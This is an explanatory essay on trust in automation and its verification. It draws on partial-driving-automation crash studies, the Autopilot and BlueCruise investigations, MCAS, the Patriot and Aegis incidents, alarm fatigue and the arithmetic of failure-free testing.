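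Cicchino looked first at motorways and similar roads, where drivers mostly use the automation. As a check, she repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or lower, where they use it much less. A ratio below 1 means the cars with partial automation had fewer crashes per mile. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Cars and crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Roads limited to 35 mph or less |
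|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting a vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

In this study, the Nissans with partial automation crashed less, but the automation is unlikely to be the main reason. Their advantage was at least as large on slow roads, where the automation was probably off most of the time. Cicchino suggests that these cars may have had better headlights, or that people who pay extra for automation drive differently. The NTSB summarises the study as finding that partial automation did not lower crash rates, which is a little too simple because it leaves out the Nissans' lower crash rate.

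A simple calculation supports her doubts. Suppose drivers have the automation on for a share u of their miles, and having it on multiplies their crash rate by k. The ratio for all their driving is then 1 − u + uk. In a Volvo trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had the automation on for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on motorways and similar roads, depending on the version. At 20%, even automation that prevented every crash while it was on would reduce the ratio only to 0.80. All four Nissan ratios are lower than that. Either Nissan owners used their automation much more than the Volvo drivers did, or chance and other differences between the cars account for a good part of the apparent reduction.

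Infrequent use would also hide harm. The BMW interval goes up to 1.17. If drivers had the automation on for 20% of their miles, that ratio would mean an 85% higher crash rate while it was on. The BMW results therefore don't rule out a serious problem with overreliance, though they give no evidence of one. Both cars had early versions of the technology, which the manufacturers have since replaced.

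Even if the ratio were known to be exactly 1, that would not show that misplaced trust does no harm, because the automation might prevent some crashes by keeping a safe distance and cause about as many by encouraging drivers to look away. Cicchino cites a field study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less likely with hands-free automation on than off in similar conditions, but also several other studies that found drivers more distracted with partial automation. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to compare drivers who use the same automation but trust it to different degrees.

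Comparisons that ignore the type of road can mislead even more. According to Cicchino, interstate highways accounted for 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but only 10% of the crashes. The crash rate per mile on interstates was therefore less than a third of the rate on other roads. If drivers used a system only on interstates, and its maker compared their crash rate with the rate on all other roads, the system would seem to prevent two-thirds of crashes even if it had no effect on safety. One study in Cicchino's review adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller difference between driving with and without Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, than the company had reported.

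### What regulators know about crashes

The largest official investigation of overreliance in cars also concerned Autopilot. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it. It said this had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

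The investigators looked at 956 crashes up to August 2023. According to the closing document, which the news site Teslarati quotes, they set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated, leaving 467. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the front of the Tesla struck something in 211 of them. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to respond in those crashes. In the other 256, the car left the road, either on a slippery surface or after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

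The 211 frontal crashes are the best candidates for overreliance. They make up 45% of the crashes NHTSA analysed in detail but only 22% of those it started with, and nobody knows how the crashes with too little data would have been classified. Having had time to respond also doesn't prove that a driver overtrusted the system. Even if misplaced trust explained all 211 crashes, calculating a rate would require the number of miles driven on Autopilot and the number of crashes attentive drivers would have had in those miles.

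In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. Tesla issued a software update meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. A few months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, listing 20 crashes in its opening document.

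That number doesn't show whether the update worked. Without it, the same cars might have had 40 such crashes over the same miles, which would make 20 a big improvement, or ten, which would mean the problem has got worse. Because of random variation, a count of 20 is also compatible with a true average of anything from about 12 to 31. The follow-up can still reach a conclusion by testing the updated cars and checking what their warnings do, but only about the design, not about the number of crashes it prevents.

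Many of the crashes in these investigations come from reports that manufacturers must make to NHTSA. Since 2021, they have had to report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone or sent them to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. But they can report only the crashes they hear about. Ford took nearly two weeks to learn of the San Antonio crash, from a post on an online forum its staff monitored, and about a month to learn of the Philadelphia crash, when NTSB investigators asked for details.

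Ford filed 35 such reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB reviewed the source of each. In 16 cases Ford had heard from the driver or the driver's representative, and in 11 the source is unknown. Ford attributed two to data sent by the car, but according to the description of one, the driver reported it. The cars send data to Ford, but not direct signs of a crash such as an airbag deploying.

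If drivers are the main source, the reports are unlikely to be a fair sample. Drivers who blame the car have more reason to call the manufacturer than drivers who were looking at their phones. Fatal crashes are also more likely to reach the press or an investigator. Three of Ford's 35 reports involved deaths. That share probably overstates how often crashes with partial automation are fatal, since Ford must have missed more minor crashes than fatal ones.

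Differences in reporting also make comparisons between manufacturers unreliable. Suppose two companies' cars crash equally often, but one company learns of 90% of its crashes because its cars report them automatically, and the other learns of 30%. The first company will seem to have three times as many crashes. The NTSB found discrepancies between manufacturers in the number of crashes they reported and how they learned of them, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive. A buyer or regulator who ranked manufacturers by these reports might therefore penalise the one with the most complete crash records.

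### Experiments on missed failures

In an experiment, researchers decide when the system fails, so they can measure the share of failures that people miss. In Skitka's simulated flying task, students using an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students working without one. This difference is the effect of having the aid, not of trusting it too much, because even sensible users would check their gauges less often with an aid that is usually right.

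*Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation watched for engine faults and corrected them. They had to step in when the automation missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, and for others it switched every ten minutes between correcting most faults and little more than half. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied caught about four in five.

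This suggests that people monitor less when a system behaves steadily, whatever its average reliability. By the break-even rule, varying the reliability to keep operators alert would help only if it increased the number of failures by a smaller factor than it reduced the share that operators missed, which in this experiment fell to a little under a third. Even the more reliable automation in the experiment left about one fault in eight uncorrected. Like Skitka's error rates, these detection rates do not carry over to a real cockpit. Operators of systems that fail once in thousands of hours may well miss a larger share of failures, because they have much less reason to expect one.

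A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, for example a system that only gathers and analyses information and one that also chooses an action and carries it out. More automation was correlated with better performance when the system worked (a rank correlation of +0.51 across 16 studies) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine studies).

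In the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90. People may lose their grasp of a situation more easily when they no longer make the decisions. But the results for individual studies indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

These correlations also don't show how much riskier automation is, only whether performance got significantly better or worse as automation increased. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If they are right, the general pattern may still hold in many workplaces, but someone assessing a particular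 control room would need evidence from that control room or a realistic simulation of it.

Studies of drivers use more realistic tasks but usually measure attention instead of missed failures. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some, but not all, of the studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation on. Looking away increases crash risk by an amount that depends on timing, so measuring glances alone is not enough to estimate crashes.

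### How well trust predicts reliance

Misplaced trust can cause accidents only if it affects what operators do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The correlation between the two across people was quite low on average, so people who said they trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence when reliability improved.

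If trust predicts reliance only weakly, it predicts accidents even more weakly. Suppose that trust correlates with reliance at 0.3, that reliance correlates with missed failures at 0.3, and that trust has no other effect on misses. The correlation between trust and missed failures is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so differences in trust explain less than 1% of the variation in misses. With those correlations, a trust questionnaire would be nearly useless for predicting which drivers will crash.

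There are two reasons not to conclude that trust hardly matters. One is that poor measurement lowers correlations. A short questionnaire measures trust imperfectly, and a few minutes in a laboratory measure someone's usual reliance even less well. When researchers followed the same people over time, as in the process-control work that Lee and See review, changes in trust helped to predict changes in reliance. But their models could also use each person's earlier behaviour, which makes reliance easier to predict, so the high figures from that work are not directly comparable with the correlations between people.

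The other reason is that a correlation between people reflects only the differences between them. If nearly every driver believes that their car will stop for a stationary vehicle at 75 mph, that belief cannot explain why some drivers crash and others do not. Which drivers encounter a stationary vehicle will be mostly a matter of chance. Correcting the belief might still prevent many crashes, but only a study that changed drivers' trust and then counted their crashes could show how many.

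## How gaps in verification push trust too high or too low

When nearly every operator of a system holds the same mistaken belief, the belief probably has a common source. The developers may have permitted something they hadn't tested, or found a fault and not passed it on. An assessor can find many of these gaps before an accident by comparing the test reports with what operators are allowed, expected and taught to do.

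### Permission that goes beyond the tests

The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E did well in independent tests of its collision warning and automatic emergency braking. For a stopped car ahead, the US government's rating programme tested the warning at up to 45 mph and the braking at up to 25 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also tested the braking at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested at up to about 50 mph. But Ford let drivers use hands-free BlueCruise at up to 80 mph. The NTSB notes that the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia happened well above the tested speeds, at 74.7 and 72.4 mph.

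The gap is wider than those speeds suggest, because braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed. The table shows how far from a stationary car braking must start to avoid a collision, using the NTSB's assumptions of braking at 1 g and a 0.2-second delay.

| Speed | Where the speed comes from | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | US braking tests | 28 feet |
| 50 mph | Euro NCAP test | 97 feet |
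| 75 mph | San Antonio crash | 208 feet |
| 80 mph | Hands-free limit | 237 feet |

At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the sensors have to recognise a stationary car from more than seven times as far away as in a 25 mph test. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stopped Elantra from about 42 feet away, 0.4 seconds before impact. That distance would have been enough at 25 mph, but at 72 mph the car needed nearly 200 feet to stop.

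Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect this generation of radar and camera systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Owners would have struggled to learn this from the manual. According to one passage, the system detects moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. Elsewhere Ford warns that performance may degrade in conditions including darkness. A driver who read both passages could reasonably conclude that the braking still works at 75 mph at night, only slightly less well.

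Many drivers probably never read those passages and judge by what the car lets them do. If Ford lets them take their hands off the wheel at 75 mph, it is natural to assume someone has checked that the car can stop from that speed. There is no direct evidence that either BlueCruise driver reasoned this way, but nothing in the car's behaviour would have corrected that assumption.

A new US standard, which most new vehicles must meet by September 2029, narrows the gap. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph the brakes must come on, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car, so hands-free driving at 80 mph would still go beyond what the standard guarantees. The NTSB wants the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that set maximum speeds for partial automation based on what the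 whole system can do. A manufacturer that cannot test up to the highest speed its system allows can lower that limit to the highest speed tested.

### Assumptions about what the operator will do

Developers can test a machine thoroughly but only assume that the operator will step in when it fails. Boeing did this with MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from only one of two sensors, so one false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

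Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classed the hazard in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. This classification determined how reliable the system had to be. US certification guidance allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The assumption about pilots therefore relaxed the requirement by a factor of up to 10,000 and made a single sensor acceptable.

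Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that the engineers had simulated only the nose-down movement and not the faulty sensor behind it. In the real flights, the bad reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with several apparent problems at once. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the NTSB's finding that the crews of the two accident flights and a third flight that narrowly avoided a crash responded differently from one another and not as Boeing had assumed. A congressional committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

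The MCAS crashes are an exception to the usual pattern of operators trusting automation too much. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air pilots could not have had too much trust in it, and both crews tried to counteract it. They believed, with reason but wrongly, that the aircraft would behave like earlier 737s. Boeing's misplaced trust in the pilots was more serious.

Before the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim as instructed, but at their speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand, and they switched the power back on. Operators need to be told about a fault, but someone also has to check that they can carry out the remedy.

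A test with real operators can also give a false result if they know what is coming. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes the US Navy's tests of Aegis, its shipborne air defence system. Threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the test area warned crews that something was about to happen. According to government auditors, crews could deduce the direction, timing and type of the threats. The results showed how well forewarned crews performed, and a crew at the end of a quiet watch would probably do worse.

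An assessor can find gaps of this kind by marking every point in the safety case that depends on the operator noticing something or acting within a certain time. The assessor can then check whether typical operators have done it without being told in advance, and with all the alarms the fault would set off.

### Known faults that operators never hear about

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. It had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

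*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, found that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects before these errors occurred. The developers did not fully correct the problem in software upgrades, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. Crews still believed that Patriot would not mistake aircraft for missiles when it did so in both shootdowns.

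Radio identification of friendly aircraft was also unreliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that it had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. According to British Ministry of Defence findings reported by The Register (2004), the Tornado's identification system had failed, and the Patriot crew were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

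The Army's training made crews less likely to question a classification. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question, with training built on rote drills. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officials acknowledged in an Army briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air. In some of the 2003 incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was not firing automatically, and a human confirmed the wrong classification.

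Telling the crews about the fault might not have saved the aircraft. In the Tornado's case, the battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and waiting would have risked a hit from what looked like a missile aimed at its own radar. Ding doubts that even experienced operators had enough time or information to overrule the system. Communication links were also weak, so a crew that doubted a classification might have had no better information to act on.

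The information would have been more useful to the people who wrote the procedures. If they had taken the fault seriously, they could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board later recommended, or required crews to seek confirmation before firing at a lone object.

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy had several trained sailors assess each object. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned crews that their friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning, a warning Patriot crews needed too. But the manual instructed them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. A crew could know that the equipment was unreliable and still have to fire because it received no correct reply. Kahn and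 colleagues give no rates of mistaken firings for the two systems, so their comparison doesn't show that the Navy's approach was safer.

Anyone reading a test report can usefully ask, for each fault, what an operator would see when it occurred, where she would have learned to recognise it, and what she could do about it in the time available. If she could do nothing, a warning in the training course will not be enough.

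### Success in easy conditions

Patriot's reputation rested on the 1991 Gulf War, in which it seemed to shoot down many Iraqi Scud missiles. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Even destroying every Scud would have shown little about Patriot's ability to tell missiles from friendly aircraft. Telling them apart was most of the task in 2003, when there were nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board.

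An accident in 1991 had already shown that a system's good record is weak evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar conditions. On 25 February, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO report quoted in the AI Incident Database attributes the failure to a software error that grew the longer the system ran.

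Patriot counted time in tenths of a second, and its computer stored one-tenth as a binary number that was too small by about 0.000000095. After eight hours, the clock was off by less than three-hundredths of a second. According to the GAO, the radar then looked for a Scud about 55 metres from the right place, which was close enough to find it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second. After that long, the clock was off by about 0.34 seconds and the radar looked 687 metres from the right place.

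No number of successful eight-hour runs would have revealed this fault. Ding reports that specialists knew about it and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it. Crews had no reason to restart the system more often, because it had always worked.

Operators and managers tend to measure experience in hours, miles or years. To judge whether a system can handle a difficult condition, they should count how often it has operated in that condition. For the San Antonio driver, that count may have been zero, despite his thousands of miles in the car.

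### Alarms tested only for detection

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. The company told the NTSB that the sensors might mistake signs or bridges for vehicles, and that needless sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Developers of almost any warning system face a similar choice, since they can usually catch more hazards by accepting more false alarms. If they test or report only how many hazards the system detects, they may give operators a system that does very well in tests even though nearly all its alerts in use are false.

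The share of alarms that are true depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of checks in which there is a hazard, d the chance that the system detects a hazard, and a the chance that it gives an alarm when there is none. Then:

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

In the earlier example, a hazard was present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The system detected 99% of hazards and gave false alarms in 1% of safe checks, so about 9% of its alarms were true. If it gave false alarms in 2% of safe checks instead, the share of true alarms would fall to 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01998), or about 4.7%.

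Developers may not notice this in testing, because hazards are often far more common in tests than in use. If half the test cases contain a hazard, about 98% of the same system's alarms are true. Better detection would hardly help in use, since even catching every hazard would raise the share of true alarms only to 4.8%. To make half the alarms true, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 2% of safe checks to about 0.1%, which is roughly the rate at which hazards occur.

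An operator who expects one alarm in 20 to be true trusts this system about the right amount, but she may still rely on it too little if she ignores its alarms. With 4.7% of alarms true, responding is worthwhile if missing a real hazard would be more than about 21 times as bad as answering an alarm. If answering takes a minute and a miss could kill someone, she should answer every one.

The same arithmetic can lead people to trust a system too much if they hear only how accurate it is. In 2003, US Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Measured against the 41,000 coalition flights, that was about one error in 20,000. A commander who knew only the rate per flight would have had far too much confidence in any single decision to fire.

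### What false alarms do in practice

In June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into another that had stopped near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The track circuit that should have detected the stopped train had failed, so the automatic control system kept signaling the following train to proceed. The controllers' display raised an alarm when a train disappeared from the system, but they received thousands of track-circuit alarms a week and had become used to dismissing them. In its 2010 report, the NTSB found that the number of alarms had made them less effective.

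On the day of the crash, a controller who noticed the alarm would have had little time to act. But the circuit had been failing to detect trains since workers replaced a part five days earlier, and most of those trains had passed through without harm. After near-collisions in 2005, the Metro's engineers had developed a test that would have found the fault, but the Metro did not use it across the network. Better use of that test would have been a more dependable safeguard than asking controllers to pick out one alarm among thousands.

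Hospitals have better data on how often alarms are false. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

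An alarm can be correct and still not be useful. For example, a monitor may correctly report that a patient's heart rate has briefly crossed a limit when the patient needs no treatment. A developer would count this as a successful detection, although it only interrupts the nurse again. Tests of an alarm should therefore measure how often staff need to act on it, as well as how often it is correct.

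Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital to see whether alarms that needed no action affected their behaviour. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more such alarms in the previous two hours. False alarms may have eroded their trust, but the delay could also arise because sicker patients set off more alarms and keep nurses busier. The films cannot fully separate these explanations.

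In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues tested whether false alerts had a "cry wolf" effect, making air traffic controllers miss more true alerts or respond more slowly. They analysed 495 alerts from five US control centres, each warning that two aircraft were getting too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share varied considerably between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. Controllers had often started to move the aircraft apart before the alert sounded.

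One plausible reason for the difference is that more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with 11% in the hospital study. Another is that controllers could check an alert at a glance because they were already watching the same aircraft on radar, whereas a nurse may have to walk to another room. The study shows that a high false-alarm rate doesn't prove that operators ignore real hazards, so an assessor needs to look at their responses to true alarms. It doesn't show that false alarms are harmless, and a comparison of five centres could miss a modest effect.

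### How trust falls after an error and how it recovers

False alarms reduce trust gradually, but a single visible error can lower it at once. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes failed to respond properly. Trust fell when the fault appeared, then recovered over later trials. Some of that recovery happened while the fault continued, apparently because people learned to work around it. A fault that operators understand and can manage may do less lasting damage to trust than one they can't predict.

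In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to stake their pay on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than a model's.

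Suppose one visible error lowers trust by as much as 50 correct outputs raise it (the figure is invented). In 1,000 outputs, a system that is right 97% of the time makes 30 errors. It would need 1,500 correct outputs to offset them but produces only 970, so trust in it declines. A system that is right 99% of the time makes 10 errors. It needs 500 correct outputs to offset them and produces 990, so trust in it grows. Any such imbalance between the effects of errors and correct outputs would make operators distrust some systems that are good enough to use.

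Operators' trust depends on the errors they can see. Suppose one system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, all of them obvious, while another makes 50, of which 45 are hidden. Operators will probably trust the second system more, although it fails more often, because they see only five of its mistakes. A developer who fixes only the mistakes that users complain about can therefore raise trust faster than reliability.

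People's trust in a system may also change more than their behaviour does. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of people using AI advice. In the only one that deliberately introduced AI errors, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people's reliance on the advice fell less than their trust ratings and remained too high. This seems to contradict the 2015 experiments, but the tasks were different. Dietvorst's participants had to commit to either the model or the human, and someone unwilling to hand a whole task to a system may still accept its next suggestion.

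Fike and colleagues also cite research suggesting that trust does not return the way it was lost. People may blame a failure on a temporary outside cause and carry on as before, or they may need an explanation before they trust the system again. Six studies are too few to settle how long recovery takes, and most of them did not measure what people did after an error. An organisation that has fixed a fault should not assume that a few weeks of good performance will restore operators' trust, or that operators who say they distrust the system have started checking it more.

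### The Vincennes: a misread display

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of too little trust. Citing the 2024 paper that compares Aegis with Patriot, they write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

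The official investigation does not support that account. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirms that Aegis collected accurate data, but adds that nobody had ever claimed it could identify an aircraft's type and that people still had to judge that. The crew therefore had no correct identification from Aegis to reject.

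The crew made its first error soon after the airliner took off, when a sailor picked up a radio code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The airport it had left also served military aircraft, and the sailor had to adjust his equipment by hand to follow a moving target. He may have left it pointing at the airport and picked up a signal from another aircraft on the ground.

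The second error was another sailor's repeated report, in the last minute, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The recorded data show that it was climbing, and his own screen would have shown this. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report to the captain without checking his own display, and later said that he knew the men and had no reason to doubt them. He trusted his colleagues too much, but there is no sign that he distrusted Aegis.

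Investigators could not fully explain why the sailor reported a descent. The senior officers who reviewed the case pointed to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. Ding puts more weight on the design. The display gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling. During development, an engineer with combat experience had argued for an indicator that would show this. Crew members may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for its altitude. By another account, Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and would have been misled by trusting it.

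The general who first reviewed the investigation thought the altitude report might have been pivotal, while the chairman doubted that it had determined the captain's decision. Both were defending an officer under their command, so their views on blame deserve some caution. The finding that Aegis had the correct altitude is more reliable, because it comes from the ship's own recordings.

Showing the crew how reliable Aegis was would have been the remedy if they had distrusted it, but it would not have helped a sailor who misread his screen or an officer who didn't look at his. The chairman recommended showing on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would no longer have to work it out or rely on someone else's report.

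## How much trust a body of test evidence supports

Even an accurate and complete test report supports only limited trust. If the system never failed during testing, simple arithmetic gives the limit.

### What a run without failures shows

Take a system that fails in a share p of its uses, and treat each use as an independent trial. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. By convention, an assessor rejects any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value she can't reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

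95% upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 trouble-free uses and 0.99% after 300. So 300 trouble-free uses only just exclude a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence. Of 100 systems that fail in 1% of uses, about five would still get through 300 uses without a failure.

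For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of uses. To support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 hours, the system must run for about 30,000 hours without failing, or nearly three and a half years day and night.

The upper limit is a cautious figure, not a best guess. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate and then sees n successes in n trials. It puts the chance of success on the next trial at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 good outputs, the chance that the next one fails is therefore 1 in 302, about a third of the upper limit. An operator who wants to know how many corrections to expect this week can use the lower figure. If one missed failure could kill someone, the upper limit is the safer guide.

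They apply similar reasoning to running time. An observer who knows only that a system has run for a year without failing should give it an even chance of failing within the next year.

A single failure raises the amount of testing needed to support a claimed failure rate by more than half. If m is the average number of failures the claimed rate would produce during the test, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m). Setting this to 0.05 gives m ≈ 4.74, compared with about 3 for a test with no failures.

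| Failures seen in the test | Hours needed to support 1 failure in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

These figures assume that the testers chose the number of hours in advance. If they planned 30,000 hours, saw one failure and extended the test to 47,400, they gave the system a second chance. A system that really fails once in 10,000 hours would pass under that policy 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Anyone relying on the report should therefore find out what the testers originally planned.

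A trouble-free use also counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed a problem. An operator who checks one output in five has checked 60 outputs after 300 uses. If all 60 were correct, they support an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% that 300 checked outputs would support.

### Tests that resemble the use

The formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will face. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Testers who want to find faults choose hard or suspicious cases, so the share of tests the system fails is not a reliable estimate of how often it will fail in use. That share could be too high because the cases are hard, or too low if the testers looked in the wrong places. Testers can correct for this by weighting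 each kind of case by how often it occurs in use, but they have to know that frequency. Zhao makes the same point about the benchmarks developers use to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents.

Repetition also weakens the evidence. If 300 tests consist of 30 situations run ten times each, and the system always does the same thing in the same situation, the tests count as only 30 trials. The upper limit is then 9.5%.

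*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles driven by an autonomous car are independent. It reports that, under some starting beliefs, seeing a few failures can let her confidence in the car keep growing towards certainty. A plausible explanation is that a perfect record might mean only that every mile tested the same thing, whereas scattered failures show that the miles differ.

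A large total of test hours can include very little evidence about one condition. If a system has run for 10,000 hours without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03% an hour. But if only 200 of those hours were at night, the limit for night use is 3/200, or 1.5% an hour, which is about one failure in 67 hours. The overall figure is valid only for operators who also use the system at night 2% of the time. To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours at night, testers need 30,000 hours of night running without failure. With the same mix of day and night, that would take 1.5 million hours in total, so it makes more sense to schedule extra night tests. Similarly, the Mach-E's braking tests at 25 mph do not count as trials at 75 mph.

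Testers can't do this for every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that are each present or absent, such as darkness, rain and roadworks, make 1,024 combinations, and 30,000 hours for each comes to about 31 million hours. So testers have to argue that some conditions make no difference. For a radar, physics supports the argument that darkness doesn't matter. The argument is harder to make for a system that learned from examples, because nobody specified which features of its input it should use.

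Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend breaking down a learned system's accuracy by type of case and comparing the data used to build it with data from where people will use it. They also want developers to find out whether performance falls gradually or suddenly near the edge of the permitted conditions. As remedies, they suggest designing for somewhat wider conditions than the system should meet, as a safety margin, and warning the operator near the edge, though the system may have trouble detecting that it is there. They consider validating a stated set of operating conditions an unsolved problem.

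### One operator's experience and a fleet's

One person can rarely gather enough experience to justify high trust. The San Antonio driver had driven his car nearly 12,000 miles. Even if he had used BlueCruise the whole time without a failure, those miles would have supported an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 4,000 miles. The combined miles of ten thousand drivers with the same failure-free record would support a limit of one in 40 million miles.

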